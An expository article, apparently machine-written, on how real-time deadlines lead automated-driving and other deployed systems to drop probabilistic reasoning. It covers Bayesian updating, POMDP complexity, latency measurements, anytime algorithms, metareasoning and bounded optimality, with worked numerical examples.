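# Real-time deadlines and the loss of uncertainty reasoning in deployed systems

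## Decisions under uncertainty and the time available for them

A real-time system is a computer system whose answers lose some or all of their value after a deadline. Examples include the software that brakes an automated vehicle and a filter that screens a chatbot's reply before it reaches the user. Many of these systems also have to act on incomplete information, because sensors are noisy, objects block the view of other objects, and no instrument measures what another driver intends. Probability theory and decision theory describe how to choose the best action in that situation, but the full calculation usually takes longer than the deadline allows, so engineers simplify it. The software may treat the most probable reading of the sensor data as certain, plan for a single predicted future, leave out the option of looking again, or discard doubtful detections. Much of the public evidence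 on the consequences comes from automated driving, which planning researchers use as a test problem and where serious crashes lead to official investigations.

### Belief, expected cost and the value of information

Take a car on a dark road whose sensors register a pale shape at the edge of the lane. It is either a pedestrian about to step out or a sheet of plastic. A belief is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, which here means just two numbers: say 10% for the pedestrian and 90% for the plastic. (All the figures in this example are made up.)

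Bayesian updating revises the belief as observations arrive. The software multiplies the probability of each state by the probability that this state would have produced the observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the next camera frame yields the label "walking", which happens 90% of the time with a pedestrian and 10% of the time with plastic. The products are 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09 for a pedestrian and 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09 for plastic, so the belief in a pedestrian rises from 10% to 50%. A second "walking" frame would raise it to 90% if the two frames' errors are independent. Successive frames from one camera often share errors, so in practice the second frame is weaker evidence.

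The expected loss of an action is the sum of the losses from its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 1,000 units and a hard stop has a loss of 20, to cover discomfort and the risk that the car behind fails to stop. Just before the "walking" frame, the belief in a pedestrian was 10%, so driving on had an expected loss of 0.10 × 1,000 = 100. Braking has a loss of 20 whether or not a pedestrian is there. The car should therefore brake, as it should at any belief above 2%. Under the most-likely-state assumption, the car acts as if the most probable state were certain. That state is plastic, which gives no reason to brake, so the car drives on at five times the expected loss of stopping. The 10% estimate was good, but the car discarded it before choosing an action.

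The car's third option is to wait for one more frame. The value of information is the expected gain from observing something before choosing. With probability 0.18 the frame will read "walking", the belief will rise to 50%, and the car will brake at a cost of 20. With probability 0.82 it will read something else, the belief will fall to about 1.2%, and driving on will have an expected cost of about 12. The overall expected cost is 13.6, against 20 for braking at once, so the extra frame is worth 6.4 units. But the car keeps moving while it waits, and if the lost distance adds more than 6.4 units of expected cost, it should brake now. If the software already treats the plastic as certain, the calculation gives the extra frame no value, because no reading could change the decision.

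*Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) gives the standard justification for weighing actions by expected cost. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices satisfy a few consistency axioms behaves as though maximizing expected utility, which is expected cost with the sign reversed. Horvitz also points out that the axioms govern how to reason with a list of hypotheses once an engineer has written one down, but not which hypotheses belong on the list. If "pedestrian" is missing from the list, correct updating cannot add it.

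### From the sensors to the brakes

In a vehicle, these calculations are usually divided among a chain of separate programs that send each other messages. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes the common arrangement in its study of Apollo and Autoware, two widely used driving systems. A lidar, or laser scanner, measures the surroundings at a fixed rate and produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points where the beam hit something. Detection software fits a box around each group of points that looks like an object. Tracking links the boxes from successive scans to give each object a history of positions, headings and speeds. Prediction turns these histories into likely paths over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed for the vehicle, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. A localization program runs alongside these and works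 out where the vehicle is.

So the planner typically receives a list of boxes with labels and predicted paths. A detector may well have computed a 10% chance that a shape was a person, but the planner receives that number only if the message has a field for it.

The programs also run on different schedules. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes one configuration of Autoware in which localization has a deadline of 20 milliseconds (ms), perception runs on a 100 ms timer, and control runs on a 30 ms timer. A braking command can therefore depend on data of several different ages. Yano and Azumi conclude that correct timing is a property of the whole path from sensor to actuator. That path can be late even when every program meets its own deadline.

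### Planning several steps ahead

The plastic-sheet example involved one choice. Driving is a long sequence of them, and each affects what the sensors will pick up next. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. As Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016), in *DESPOT*, define it, a POMDP has six parts:

- a set S of states, a set A of actions and a set Z of observations;
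- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- an observation function O(s′, a, z), the probability of observing z after action a has led to s′;
- a reward R(s, a), which is a cost with the sign reversed.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the software never receives the state itself, only observations, and so has to work from a belief b. After each action and observation the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

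b′(s′) = η · O(s′, a, z) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The sum carries the old belief forward through the model of how things move. The factor O weighs the result by how well each state explains the new observation, and η rescales the total to one. The value of a belief, when every later choice is the best available, is then

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) · R(s, a) + γ · Σ_z p(z | b, a) · V(b′) ]

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The first sum is the immediate reward. The second averages over everything the sensors might report next. The value of information needs no term of its own here, because an action that produces telling observations leads to sharper beliefs, and sharper beliefs allow better choices later on.

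Cai and Hsu (2021), in *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving*, built a POMDP of this sort for a vehicle in dense, unregulated traffic. The sensors measure other road users' positions and speeds imperfectly, and cannot measure which route each one intends to take or whether its driver is attentive or distracted, so the belief covers all of this. The vehicle has nine actions: move left, keep the lane or move right, each combined with speeding up, holding speed or slowing down. The penalty for a collision grows with the square of the speed.

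To pick an action, a planner can build a belief tree with the current belief as its root. The tree branches once for every action, each of those branches splits for every possible observation, and this repeats down to the chosen depth. The number of leaves is (actions × observations) to the power of the depth. With 9 actions, 10 observations and 4 steps, that is 90⁴, or about 66 million, and a fifth step raises it to 5.9 billion. Ten observations is also a big simplification. If ten neighboring vehicles could each give two distinguishable readings, there would be 1,024 possible observations per step, and the four-step tree would have about 7 quadrillion leaves.

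Evidence from complexity theory suggests that this growth comes mostly from the problem itself, not from clumsy methods. When the state is fully visible, standard methods such as dynamic programming find an optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the state is only partly observed. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. They also showed that, even with unlimited computation beforehand, there is most likely no efficient program for following an optimal policy while the system is running.

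Finding a nearly optimal policy can also be hard. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, showed that for several variants of the problem, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best unless certain complexity classes are equal. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* concludes that if a plan may run for any number of steps and later rewards are not discounted, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

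Apart from undecidability, these results depend on unproved assumptions. Nobody has proved that PSPACE contains problems that cannot be solved in polynomial time, although nearly all specialists expect it, and it would follow from P≠NP, which is also still open. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, recounts that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP≠VNP, an algebraic relative of P≠NP that complexity theorists had long treated as a warm-up for it.

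The results also concern the worst case, and a particular driving problem might be easier. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich et al., 2022) and *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) give conditions under which near-optimal planning takes quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. The condition in the second paper is that some rule can guess the state from a single observation and be right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. Then, with probability 1 − δ, at least one guess from roughly the last log(1/δ)/ρ steps was right. The planner cannot tell which one, but it can keep a probability distribution over when the correct guess occurred, which compactly summarizes the whole history.

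How much this helps on the road depends on ρ, because the exponent in the running time grows as 1/ρ. In Cai and Hsu's model, a single observation contains positions and speeds but not intentions. If each of ten neighboring vehicles has two possible routes and a driver who is either attentive or distracted, about a million hidden states look identical at any one instant. No rule for guessing the state from that observation can then guarantee better than a one-in-a-million chance of being right for every state. The theorem still holds, but its bound on the running time is astronomically large. Practical planners instead search a small random sample of the tree.

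### What fits into a tenth of a second

*Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 ms as the conventional planning cycle for automated driving. A car at 45 mph covers about 2 m in that time. Visiting 66 million leaves in 100 ms would allow 1.5 nanoseconds for each, about five clock cycles of a 3 GHz processor, and each leaf represents several seconds of simulated traffic. The paper's planner is exceptionally fast, partly because it makes the simplifying assumption that all uncertainty disappears after the next action. It simulates about 1,700 branches per millisecond on eight processor threads, so 66 million would take around 39 seconds.

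Planning is also only one of the programs that share the available time. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines end-to-end latency as the full delay from sensor input to actuator output, including the running time of each program and the transport of data between them. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured most of this path on a full-size vehicle running Autoware. Their figures leave out the time the sensors need to capture a scene and the time the brakes need to respond, so the true totals are somewhat higher. The distances below are their latencies multiplied by a speed of 45 mph.

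| Perception to decision | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency (ms) | 522 | 789 | 1,037 | 1,418 |
| Distance covered at 45 mph (m) | 10.5 | 15.9 | 20.9 | 28.5 |

I would not read these as typical of commercial fleets.

These figures come from a single vehicle with a March 2024 release of the software, so they are a weak guide to commercial fleets. Of the 522 ms, 369 ms went into passing messages through ROS 2, the software that connects the car's programs. ROS 2 converts data into a message format, copies it and converts it back. In the planning stage, messages took 112 of the 119 ms, and the planning computation itself took about 7 ms on average. Removing probabilities from the planner to save time would have shortened only this computation. He and Shi estimate that moving the data through shared memory instead would cut the mean to 290 ms.

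The order in which a processor runs its tasks also affects delay. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) reports that new scheduling rules alone cut the worst-case delay between the lidar and the collision estimate by 63%, to under 25 ms, in a simulated benchmark modeled on Autoware.

Detection takes more computation. Pham and colleagues found that 3D detection took an average of 116 ms in Apollo and 128 ms in Autoware. When they fed Apollo recorded lidar data at 20 scans per second, or one every 50 ms, it dropped 52.7% of the scans, so the information in them was lost before any reasoning about uncertainty began.

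The average response time hides the slowest cycles, which matter most. A single late response is enough to cause a collision, even if the previous thousand were on time. At ten cycles a second, the slowest 1% occur about once every ten seconds. Pham and colleagues found that detection takes longer as the number of detected objects rises, so delays tend to be worst in crowded scenes, where there is most to hit. Such scenes barely affect the average because they are rare. Apollo detected more than 50 obstacles in fewer than 0.3% of nearly 300,000 recorded scans.

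Yano and Azumi explain that designing for the slowest possible cycle rarely works because running time on modern processors varies with the scene, the state of the hardware and whatever else is running. A guaranteed upper limit is far too high to be useful, while the longest time observed in tests, plus a safety margin, can still be too short. Rare missed deadlines therefore remain possible, and vehicles need a fallback such as the minimal-risk maneuver, an emergency stop that runs on backup software. Deciding when to trigger that stop also involves uncertainty, since triggering it too late leaves no time to react safely and triggering it too early stops the car unnecessarily.

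### Simplifying, and keeping a record of it

The problem is older than driving software. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, argued that people and organizations have neither the information nor the computing capacity to find the best option, and that economists were wrong to model them as if they did. He called choice within these limits bounded rationality. People often cope by satisficing, which means deciding what would be good enough and taking the first option that qualifies. For example, a driver might take the first parking space within a short walk of their destination.

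Horvitz objected that satisficing can fall far short of what a more careful analysis would achieve, and that the loss may be serious when the stakes are high. The alternative was to apply decision theory to the reasoning itself and include the harm from delay in the calculation. On this view, a rough answer now can have a higher expected value than a perfect answer later, so even a strict believer in probability theory should sometimes prefer a crude rule. Anytime algorithms suit this approach well because an engineer can stop them at any moment and their answers improve the longer they run.

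An approximation is therefore not a fault in itself, but it matters a good deal whether it is documented. Jin and colleagues state what their planner assumes, say that it cannot fully account for actions taken to gather information, and compare its safety scores with those of a slower planner that does not make this approximation. Another engineer can look up the assumption and judge whether it holds on a given road. An approximation is undocumented if its assumptions and expected drawbacks appear neither in the system's interfaces nor in its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. For example, if the detection program in the earlier example passes on only its top label, the planning team receives "plastic" and cannot tell whether the probability was 51% or 99%. The car then no longer follows the rule of braking above 2%, although nobody decided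 to remove it and both programs may pass all their own tests.

Engineers leave uncertainty out of deployed systems for three main reasons, and the resulting systems can look alike from the outside. One reason is computing time. The full calculation does not fit into the cycle, so the software does a smaller one. A faster processor or faster message passing would allow it to restore some of what was left out.

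False alarms, which are detections of or reactions to hazards that are not there, are a separate reason. If the car braked hard at a belief of 10%, nine out of ten hard stops would be for plastic. Passengers dislike hard stops and the car behind may not stop in time, so engineers add filters that discard weak detections. Even an infinitely fast computer would not solve this problem. Decision theory can handle it because the calculation already includes the cost of a needless stop. In the example, driving on would have been correct if a hard stop had cost more than 100 units. The danger is that a filter discards the detection before any part of the software has weighed it against the cost of a collision.

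The remaining reason systems lose uncertainty is the interface between programs. The software has already computed the probability, but the message format has room for only one label. The remedy is to add a field for the probability and a planner that can use it.

The reasons can also combine. A message may carry only one label because someone judged, years ago and on slower hardware, that the planner had no time for more. Finding that a vehicle's software ignored a detection therefore does not explain why it did. An investigator needs separate evidence for each possible reason: timing logs for computing time, filter settings for the fear of false alarms, and message definitions for the interface.

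## How long to think: anytime algorithms and bounded optimality

Designers who take the harm from delay into account, as Horvitz proposed, have to work out how much thinking each decision justifies. From the late 1980s onward, AI researchers developed a theory that gives a rule for when a program should stop calculating and act, and defines the best program that a given computer can run.

### Answers that improve with time

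Horvitz illustrated the problem with a patient in intensive care who develops breathing trouble. A decision-support program has to estimate the probability of a dangerous condition before it recommends a risky treatment, and it has three methods. A bounding method computes upper and lower limits on the probability and keeps tightening them. A sampling method gives a useful estimate sooner but then improves more slowly. A stored rule supplies a default treatment almost immediately and never improves. While the patient is fairly stable, the bounding method gives the best result, even after accounting for the harm from waiting. If the patient's oxygen level falls, sampling becomes the better choice, and if blood pressure suddenly collapses, the stored rule does. Horvitz sketched the curves behind this comparison by hand and did not measure them, but they still show why a system with only one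 method will be badly matched to some emergencies.

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) studied the same problem in robots and introduced the term "anytime algorithm". In its example, a robot beside a conveyor belt has to classify each object before it reaches the end of the belt. A longer analysis makes a correct classification more likely. The objects emerge from behind a partition at irregular intervals, so sometimes the robot has one object and plenty of time, and sometimes several objects arrive together.

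An anytime algorithm gives an answer whenever it stops, and it can pause and resume with almost no overhead, so the robot can switch between objects. Its answers also improve predictably. A graph of their expected quality against running time is called the algorithm's performance profile. For an ordinary algorithm, the profile stays at zero until the program finishes and then jumps to its final value. Dean and Boddy point out that an ordinary algorithm is good enough if the available time hardly varies, since engineers can then pick one that fits. The case for anytime algorithms is strongest where the available time varies a lot, as it does in traffic.

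Their scheduler divides one processor among several upcoming events. It works backward from the last deadline and gives each slice of time to whichever open event would gain most from it. If every profile shows diminishing returns, meaning each extra millisecond helps less than the one before, the engineer can get as close to the best possible schedule as desired by making the slices short enough. Lemons, Ruml and colleagues note in *Triangle Search* (2023) that anytime search has since proved particularly useful in robotics, including self-driving cars.

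### When to stop

The value of computation is how much calculating for longer is expected to improve the outcome, minus the loss caused by the delay. A program should keep calculating while this value is positive and act when it is not.

Suppose a planner's answer has quality 1 − exp(−t/20) after t milliseconds. Here 0 means no better than the default action and 1 means as good as the complete calculation. Suppose also that each millisecond of delay costs 0.01 on the same scale. The net value is then

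V(t) = 1 − exp(−t/20) − 0.01t

The best time to stop is when the quality gained from one more millisecond equals the loss from waiting that millisecond. This happens when exp(−t/20)/20 = 0.01, so exp(−t/20) = 0.2 and t = 20 × ln 5, or about 32 ms.

| Thinking time (ms) | Quality | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 32 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
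| 50 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

After 100 ms the plan is almost perfect, but the car would have done slightly better by taking its default action immediately. The exact stopping time matters little here, since the table shows that any time between 20 and 50 ms gives at least 87% of the best net value.

*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) derived the general formula for profiles of this shape. If quality is 1 − exp(−kt) and each unit of time reduces the value by c, the best thinking time is ln(k/c)/k. In the example, doubling the penalty for delay to 0.02 per millisecond cuts the best time to 18 ms and the net value to 0.23. At 0.05 per millisecond or more, the planner should not start thinking. The penalty for delay therefore matters as much as the speed of the algorithm, and a car can reduce that penalty by slowing down.

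Deliberating longer can be harmful partly because information goes out of date. Dean and Boddy consider a robot that takes its sensor readings when it begins to deliberate and then has to extrapolate from them. The longer it deliberates, the worse the extrapolation becomes, so its answer can become less useful even as the calculation becomes more thorough.

Real systems seldom have such a neat formula. *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) describes a monitor that repeatedly estimates the value of computing for one more short interval and stops when the estimate is no longer positive. Zilberstein proved that this gives the best stopping time if the answer's value grows with diminishing returns, the harm from each extra moment of delay never decreases, and the checks are close together. The rule can fail when progress comes in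 jumps. If a planner produces nothing during its first 20 ms and an excellent plan just afterward, a monitor that looks only 1 ms ahead will stop it immediately.

### Stopping early with a range of probabilities

A planner that runs out of time still needs some estimate of how likely a hazard is. *Bounded Conditioning* (Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, 1989) describes an algorithm that provides one. It works on a belief network, a graph whose nodes stand for uncertain facts and whose arrows show which facts directly affect the probability of others. A computer can update the probabilities quickly if the graph has no loops, but loops make the exact calculation much harder.

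An earlier technique, Judea Pearl's method of conditioning, removes the difficulty by splitting the problem. It picks a set of nodes that together cut every loop and assumes a value for each. The remaining problem has no loops and is easy to solve. The computer repeats this for every combination of assumed values and averages the answers, weighting each by the probability of its combination. The drawback is the number of combinations, which is 32,768 for fifteen yes-or-no nodes.

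Bounded conditioning starts with the most probable combinations and keeps track of the weight of those it has not reached. An unsolved combination could put the probability of the event anywhere between 0 and 1. If the computer has solved the first j combinations, pᵢ is the answer from combination i, and wᵢ is its weight, then

lower bound = Σ pᵢwᵢ over the solved combinations

upper bound = lower bound + Σ wᵢ over the unsolved combinations

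The gap between the bounds equals the total weight of the unsolved part. It shrinks with every step and reaches zero when the calculation is complete.

Suppose the network for the pale shape on the dark road needs ten combinations. The most probable one has a weight of 0.5 and gives a 10% chance of a pedestrian. The lower bound is 0.5 × 0.10 = 5%, and the upper bound is 5% + 50% = 55%. These bounds are far apart, but both are above 2%, the threshold for braking with the losses used earlier. The car can brake immediately, because the other nine combinations cannot change the decision. If the loss from a hard stop were 200 units instead of 20, the threshold would be 20%, which lies between the bounds, and the remaining combinations might change the decision.

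The weights determine how fast the gap closes. In the worst case, all the combinations are equally probable, and solving half of them leaves a gap of 0.5. The gap closes faster when some combinations are much more probable than others. If each of the fifteen nodes independently takes its more likely value with probability 0.75, solving the most probable 15% of the combinations reduces the gap to about 0.15.

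Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper tested the algorithm on a 37-node network for intensive-care medicine, which split into 108 subproblems that each took about five seconds on the computers of the time. The gap between the bounds shrank roughly exponentially, so the early subproblems narrowed it the most. The algorithm also has limitations that would matter in a car. It has to calculate the weight of every combination before it can give any bounds. If new evidence arrives before it has finished with the old, the weights become uncertain and the bounds are harder to compute. In a vehicle with new sensor data every 100 ms, evidence would constantly arrive too early in this way.

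Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, used the same method to decide when a program should stop reasoning about a patient. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has difficulty breathing, and the program must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. Using one unnecessarily could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of fatal pneumonia, while withholding one she needs risks cardiac arrest. These losses determine the probability of respiratory failure above which the doctors should use the ventilator, like the 2% threshold for braking.

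The program predicts how much further computation will narrow the bounds. It then works out how likely the best recommendation is to change and how much the change would be worth. If the bounds already lie entirely on one side of the threshold, more computation has no value, just like an observation that cannot change the action.

This version of the network had 144 subproblems of 12 seconds each, so solving them all would have taken 29 minutes. A typical gap halved about every 36 seconds, which brought it down to a quarter of its initial size after about 72 seconds. In the sample cases that Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman tried, the estimate could cross the decision threshold well before the final answer was available.

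A tight deadline therefore does not by itself force a program to replace a probability with a label. An algorithm of this kind gives a wider range when it has less time, and a planner can still act sensibly on a wide range. If a deployed program passes on only the label "plastic", some design choice other than the deadline led it to drop the probability.

### Dividing the time among several programs

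Bounded conditioning can stop after any subproblem, but many useful algorithms cannot. Zilberstein calls an algorithm interruptible if it can return an answer at any moment. A contract algorithm also gives better answers with more time, but its total running time must be set before it starts, and it may return nothing useful if cut off early. Contract algorithms are easier to build, and they work well if engineers can predict how an answer's value will change over time. Zilberstein lists highway driving among the fields where engineers cannot predict this, because events that change the situation happen without warning.

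To make a contract algorithm interruptible, the computer runs it with a contract of 10 ms, then again from scratch with 20 ms, then 40 ms, and so on, always keeping the best answer so far. If an interruption comes after 69 ms, just before the 40 ms run would have finished at 70 ms, the best completed run is the one that took 20 ms. The system has used 3.45 times as long as that run needed. This ratio never exceeds 4, so a processor four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline. Zilberstein reports a slowdown of only about a factor of 2 in a fault-diagnosis program that used the method. His later paper, *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, shows how to choose the best sequence of contracts, with or without probabilities for the deadline.

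Most robots run several programs in a chain, and time spent on one is not available to the next. Better vision helps the path planner only if the planner has enough time left to use it. Zilberstein describes each program by a conditional performance profile, which gives the expected quality of its output for each combination of running time and input quality. Before the robot starts work, a compiler uses these profiles to calculate how best to divide any total time among the programs.

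His simplest case has two modules with qualities 1 − exp(−λ₁t) and 1 − exp(−λ₂t), where the total quality is the sum of the two. Out of a total time t, the best share for the first module is

(ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂t) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

Suppose the first module has a time constant of 20 ms (λ₁ = 1/20) and the second has one of 40 ms. With 100 ms available, the faster module should get about 43 ms and the slower one 57 ms. With only 20 ms, the faster module should get 16 ms and the slower one 4 ms. Fixed percentages for each module would therefore be wrong for most deadlines, even in a system this small.

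For larger systems, finding the best division is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Zilberstein found an efficient method that works one module at a time and gives the best division if better input always leads to better output, each module has only a few inputs, and no two modules share an earlier result. Driving software could easily break the last condition, for instance if prediction and planning both use the tracker's output. Approximate methods exist for such cases, but they do not guarantee the best division.

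A system can also adjust its division of time while it is running. If the vision module produces an unusually poor picture, the monitor can recalculate how to use the remaining time. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys many such control methods for applications such as signal interpretation and mobile robots.

### The best program for a given machine

All these methods choose how long to think about the decision at hand. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that designers should instead optimize the agent's program. They start with the agent function, which gives an action for every possible history of observations. A perfectly rational agent has the agent function with the highest expected utility. Usually no program can produce this behavior, because the best action takes time to compute and the world changes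 in the meantime.

For example, a chess program that searches every line to the end of the game would eventually find the best move, but under tournament rules it would lose on time. Its agent function would mostly output no move while the clock runs.

Russell and Subramanian therefore restrict the choice to what a particular machine M can do. Let Agent(l, M) be the behavior that results from running program l on M. An agent function is feasible if some program produces it at the right moments:

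Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run }

This is much stricter than computability, which requires only that a program produce the right output eventually. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest expected utility V on machine M, averaged over the environments **E** that it may face:

l_opt = argmaxₗ V(l, M, **E**)

A bounded-optimal program always exists, because a machine with limited memory can hold only a finite number of programs. It may make poor individual decisions, as long as no other program the machine could run would do better overall.

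Finding it is another matter, so Russell and Subramanian work with a very simple kind of machine. It has a set of decision procedures, each with a known running time and a known quality. A program is a list of these procedures in a fixed order. When time runs out or the list ends, the machine takes the action recommended by the best procedure it has completed. They proved which list is best under each of three kinds of time pressure:

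- **Fixed deadline.** The best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time.
- **Fixed time cost.** The best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the cost of its running time.
- **Stochastic deadline.** The deadline comes at a random time with known probabilities. The best program is generally a sequence that starts with quick, rough procedures and moves on to slower, better ones.

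Two hypothetical procedures show the difference. The quick one takes 20 ms and has a quality of 0.5, and the slow one takes 50 ms and has a quality of 0.9. The table gives the expected value of each possible program, with the best in bold.

| Time pressure | Quick only | Slow only | Quick, then slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline at exactly 60 ms | 0.50 | **0.90** | 0.50 |
| No deadline, each ms costs 0.01 | 0.30 | **0.40** | 0.20 |
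| Deadline equally likely at any time from 0 to 100 ms | 0.40 | 0.45 | **0.52** |

If the deadline is exactly 60 ms, running the quick procedure first is a mistake, because the slow one then won't finish until 70 ms. If the deadline is random, the quick procedure is worth the 20 ms, because it provides a result if the deadline arrives before the slow one finishes. A designer who knows only the average deadline can't tell these two cases apart.

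Russell and Subramanian tested the idea on a simulated mail sorter. A neural network reads the ZIP code on each letter, and the machine must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives, which happens at a random time. A correct bin scores 1, a wrong bin scores 0, and rejecting the letter earns a fixed score in between. They gave the sorter 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds and assumed that slower networks were more accurate.

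The optimized sequence of networks performed best at about six letters a minute, where it scored about 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became more irregular. The common rule of thumb of choosing a network that would finish in 90% of cases worked poorly when letters came quickly, and the rule of choosing one that would finish in half of cases worked poorly when they came slowly. The 7% depends on the assumed accuracy curve, so it would not carry over to a real sorter or a car, though having a quick answer ready when the deadline is uncertain would still be valuable with a different curve.

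The proofs also assume that the machine receives a signal of the deadline just in time to act. In the mail sorter, the signal is the arrival of the next letter. Russell and Subramanian set aside the case without a signal, which they compare to "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff". Driving is often closer to that case, because no signal marks the last moment at which braking can still prevent a collision. The software has to estimate that moment from uncertain distances and speeds.

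If designers do not know how likely each possible deadline is, a faster machine can also help. A "universal" program repeats the calculation, doubling the time limit each time. On a machine four times as fast, it beat the sequences that Russell and Subramanian had tuned to each pattern of letter arrivals.

### Where the theory runs into trouble

Deciding how long to think is metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, and it takes time itself. In the 32 ms example, always stopping at 25 ms has a net value of 0.46, compared with 0.48 for the best stopping time. Calculating the best time is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less than about 1.5 ms. A program could also consider how long to spend on that calculation, which starts a regress. Horvitz accepted that designers would often have to cut the regress short with a limit based on experience or a rule of thumb.

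Researchers have responded by reducing the computation that control requires or by moving it out of the running system. Horvitz and Breese include metareasoning time as a constant in their equations and use formulas that a computer can evaluate almost instantly. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman suggest working out control rules in advance when the overhead would be too high. Bounded optimality takes this advance work furthest, because the designer does all the optimizing beforehand and the machine only runs the result.

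Doing the work beforehand saves time during operation, but makes the system depend on the designer's assumptions about which situations will occur and how often. Russell and Subramanian show that small errors in the estimated quality of the procedures cause only small losses, but their proof requires the situations in use to come from the same distribution as those in training. It therefore doesn't cover a program tuned on quiet suburban streets and then used in a city center.

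Average performance profiles can also hide rare failures. An average quality of 0.8 could mean that every answer scores 0.8, or that four in five score 1 and the rest score 0. Lemons and colleagues therefore report the number of problems solved separately from average quality, which counts an unsolved problem as zero. Their results also show how much a profile depends on the type of problem. Triangle search, their anytime method, led throughout on a block-stacking task, but on large pancake-sorting puzzles at least one other algorithm had solved every problem before triangle search solved any.

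The same thing can happen within one system when a scene becomes more complex. Suppose a crowded junction doubles the example planner's time constant from 20 to 40 ms. The best stopping time rises only from 32 to 37 ms, but the plan's quality after 32 ms falls from 0.80 to 0.55. A controller with only the average profile would stop at nearly the right time but badly overestimate the plan's quality, so it would have no reason to slow the car.

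One remedy is to store the whole distribution. Zilberstein allows a profile to give the probability of each level of quality, so that a rare but disastrous result counts fully in the expected utility. But measuring the distribution takes a lot of testing. If a planner completes 10,000 independent test cycles without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At ten cycles a second, that would be about 11 failures an hour. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, instead predict performance while the algorithm is running, without offline preparation. This lets the controller adapt to an unusually hard problem, but the prediction adds to the work that must be done before the deadline.

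The choice of quality measure may be the most serious problem for a vehicle. Zilberstein tested his methods on a simulated robot with a vision module and a path planner. The planner took about 30% as long as a standard search to find paths only about 10% longer than the shortest. But path length was the only measure of a plan's quality. A short path that passes close to a blind corner would score higher than a slightly longer one that keeps its distance, and more thinking time would only make the planner more likely to choose the short path.

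Precision can mislead in the same way. If a vehicle brakes when a probability exceeds 2%, an estimate of 30% to 60% is enough to decide, but a more precise estimate of 1% to 3% is not, because it spans the threshold. Horvitz addressed this by valuing an answer according to its expected utility in the decision at hand. For a vehicle, that means scoring a plan by its expected loss, including the risk of a collision. The planner can calculate that risk only if the perception software outputs how likely each object is to be there and what it might be.

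## What perception and tracking leave out

Perception software usually computes at least some of the probabilities and error estimates that a planner needs to calculate risk. But the usual design discards much of this information before the planner receives its list of objects, and few of the steps that discard it save much computing time.

### One detection on its way to the planner

Suppose someone at the roadside is setting off on a bicycle, still at walking pace. The detector, a neural network, outputs a box for each possible object and a score for each class. It gives this person 55% for "pedestrian" and 45% for "cyclist". *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that perception software typically passes on only the most likely class, here "pedestrian", although the detector has computed the whole distribution.

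The score also has to pass a threshold, which engineers set to reduce false alarms. *Incorporating Data Uncertainty in Object Tracking Algorithms* (2021) gives the example of a detection that scores 0.71 in one frame and 0.69 in the next. A tracker with a threshold of 0.7 loses the object in the second frame, although the evidence has hardly changed. A split between classes can make this worse, because neither 0.55 nor 0.45 reaches 0.7 even when the scores together make it certain that someone is there. The paper's tracker, which takes the uncertainty of each detection into account, produced fewer false positives and identity mix-ups than the baseline but placed its boxes slightly less accurately.

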